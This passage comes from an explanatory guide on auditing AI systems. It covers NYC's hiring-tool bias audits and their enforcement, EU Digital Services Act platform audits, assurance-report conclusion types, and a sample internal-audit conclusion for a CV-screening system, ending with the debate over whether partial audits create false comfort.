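The bias auditor calculates selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the tool selects 12% of one group and 20% of another, the first group's "impact ratio" is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and still comply. The law does not cover age or disability. It also does not require anyone to check whether the selected candidates were suitable, so a tool with a good ratio may still pick people badly.

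The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, audited how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditors assessed the city's consumer and worker protection department, not the hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that they called the department's enforcement "ineffective", partly because its compliance reviews were inaccurate.

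RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one instance of possible non-compliance across 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 across the same companies. The 17 instances may not involve 17 different companies, and nobody has proved a breach. Even so, the gap is too wide for a few borderline cases to explain. Two reviewers applying the same clear criteria to the same companies should not differ this much.

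Both may have missed some breaches. The city had particular trouble when employers disclosed no AI use or posted no audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A website with no disclosure or audit looks the same whether the employer uses no AI or hides its use. To tell the difference, a reviewer needs a record that the employer did not write for the public, such as a software vendor's customer list or the employer's invoices.

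For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for bias audits. Only 18 employers had published one. The researchers could not conclude that the other 373 had broken the law, because some may not have used a hiring algorithm and others may have decided that theirs did not influence decisions enough for the law to apply. Employers make that judgement themselves and do not have to publish it.

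The city depends on similar statements about its own AI, with agencies reporting for themselves which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). In response to the state's criticism, a spokesperson pointed to a record number of tools in the latest annual report. That increase may well be progress, but it does not show how many tools are missing from the report.

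### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers duties such as assessing the risks that the company's recommendation algorithms create.

These auditors have more power than an employer's internal auditor. The platform must give them access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions, and not hamper the audit. The auditing firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. But the platform chooses and pays the firm, so the firm is less independent than a regulator.

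Under the Commission's Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436, auditors must provide reasonable assurance and are expected to test algorithmic systems as well as read about them. They give each duty a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. As with the Dutch pass rule, readers can therefore learn little from the overall result about how many duties a platform breached or how badly.

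Article 37 also requires auditors to explain in the report why they could not examine something or reach a conclusion on it. The platform must then publish the report, although it may remove confidential information. A reader who wants to know what the auditors verified should therefore look at the conclusions they did not give before the negative ones, because a negative conclusion means that they had enough evidence to reach it.

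### How to report that evidence is missing

Outside accountants have standard forms for this. Under ISAE 3000, the assurance standard, the form depends on what went wrong and how much of the subject it affects. A problem is "pervasive" if it affects so much of the subject that the reader can't rely on the rest.

| Problem | Material but contained | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a failure | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
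| The evidence is missing | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |

In a qualified conclusion, the accountant accepts the company's statement "except for" a named matter. An adverse conclusion means the statement as a whole is wrong. In a disclaimer, the accountant gives no conclusion. A claim that the evidence contradicts belongs in the first row, and a claim that the evidence can't settle belongs in the second. "Qualified" appears in both rows, so a board member who reads only that word can't tell whether the auditor found a fault or lacked a document.

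Internal auditors do not have to use these labels. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* focus on how to handle a scope limitation, meaning a restriction that prevents auditors from doing the work they planned. Auditors must first try to resolve it with management. If that fails, the head of internal audit must take it to the board.

Telling the board why evidence is missing helps, because the remedy depends on the reason. If the vendor refuses to show its prompt, the board can ask for an audit clause when the contract is renewed. If the IT department deleted the logs, the department can change the retention settings, which will help next year. But if nobody can know how rejected applicants would have performed, neither step will help, and management should drop the claim or narrow it.

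#### Germany's standard for auditing AI

Germany's institute of public auditors, the IDW, has a standard specifically for auditing AI systems, IDW PS 861, from March 2023. It builds on ISAE 3000 and applies to voluntary audits outside the audit of the annual accounts. Its criteria cover ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance.

An employer whose vendor offers a PS 861 report should ask, as with a SOC 2 report, whether it covers only the design of the controls at a particular date or also their operation over a period. The standard predates the final AI Act, does not create a presumption of compliance with it, and cannot supply the accuracy threshold that it leaves open.

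#### A sample conclusion

For the CV-screening system, an internal auditor could write:

> Internal audit examined three claims about version 4 of the CV-screening system, covering applications through the careers website from January to December 2028. The evidence supported the claim that people review rejections. For every rejection email in the mail gateway, a named recruiter had opened the CV and recorded a decision before the email went out, though our evidence does not show how carefully recruiters read the CVs. The evidence contradicted management's claim that, for sales posts, the system agrees with experienced recruiters on at least 90% of applicants. It agreed on 255 of 300, or 85% (95% confidence interval: 81% to 89%). We reached no conclusion on whether the training data was suitable, because the language model's developer holds the evidence and neither we nor the vendor can obtain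 it. More audit work would not change this. We did not examine whether the system treats ethnic groups equally. The accuracy result cannot be relied on after the vendor changes the language model.

There is deliberately no overall grade, because "partly satisfactory" would combine a sound approval process with an accuracy claim that failed, and the board could not tell which part had failed. The question about ethnic groups is listed as unexamined because a reader might otherwise assume that an audit of a hiring system had covered discrimination.

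### Does partial assurance help, or does it create false comfort?

Critics argue that a limited audit can be worse than none. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn that badly designed audits can hide problems and give false assurance. A company may choose tests it expects to pass and then advertise the result. Even an honest auditor tends to examine whatever is easiest, and more people are likely to hear that a system was audited than to learn what the audit excluded.

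The Dutch audit offers some support for this worry. After the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported its findings, the responsible state secretary asked the government's own IT and privacy officers whether the government could responsibly keep using the six algorithms while it fixed the shortcomings. Their assessments gave her enough assurance to continue. But the Court reported that several of the organisations did not fully accept its findings, and it found the responses of the police and the migration department worrying.

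The case for partial assurance is that auditors would otherwise usually report nothing. If the Court had waited until it could measure bias in all nine algorithms, parliament would not have learned that an agency could not check its own passport-photo software. The state secretary also had departments start work on the shortcomings. Many of these, such as uncontrolled access, could be fixed without a technical study. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was similarly useful because it identified the parts of the report's argument that readers should not rely on.

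The dispute is about what readers believe after reading a report, which the audits described here did not measure, so neither side has much direct evidence. The critics are probably right about audits where the audited company picks the scope and the result is a badge or a single grade. Their objection is much weaker when the auditor picks the claims and reports each gap as prominently as each finding.

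Before the report goes to the full board, an internal auditor can easily test how directors will understand it by giving the draft to two or three of them and asking which of management's eight claims about the CV-screening system are now established. If a director answers that the system does not discriminate, the auditor has to rewrite the report, even if every sentence in it is true.
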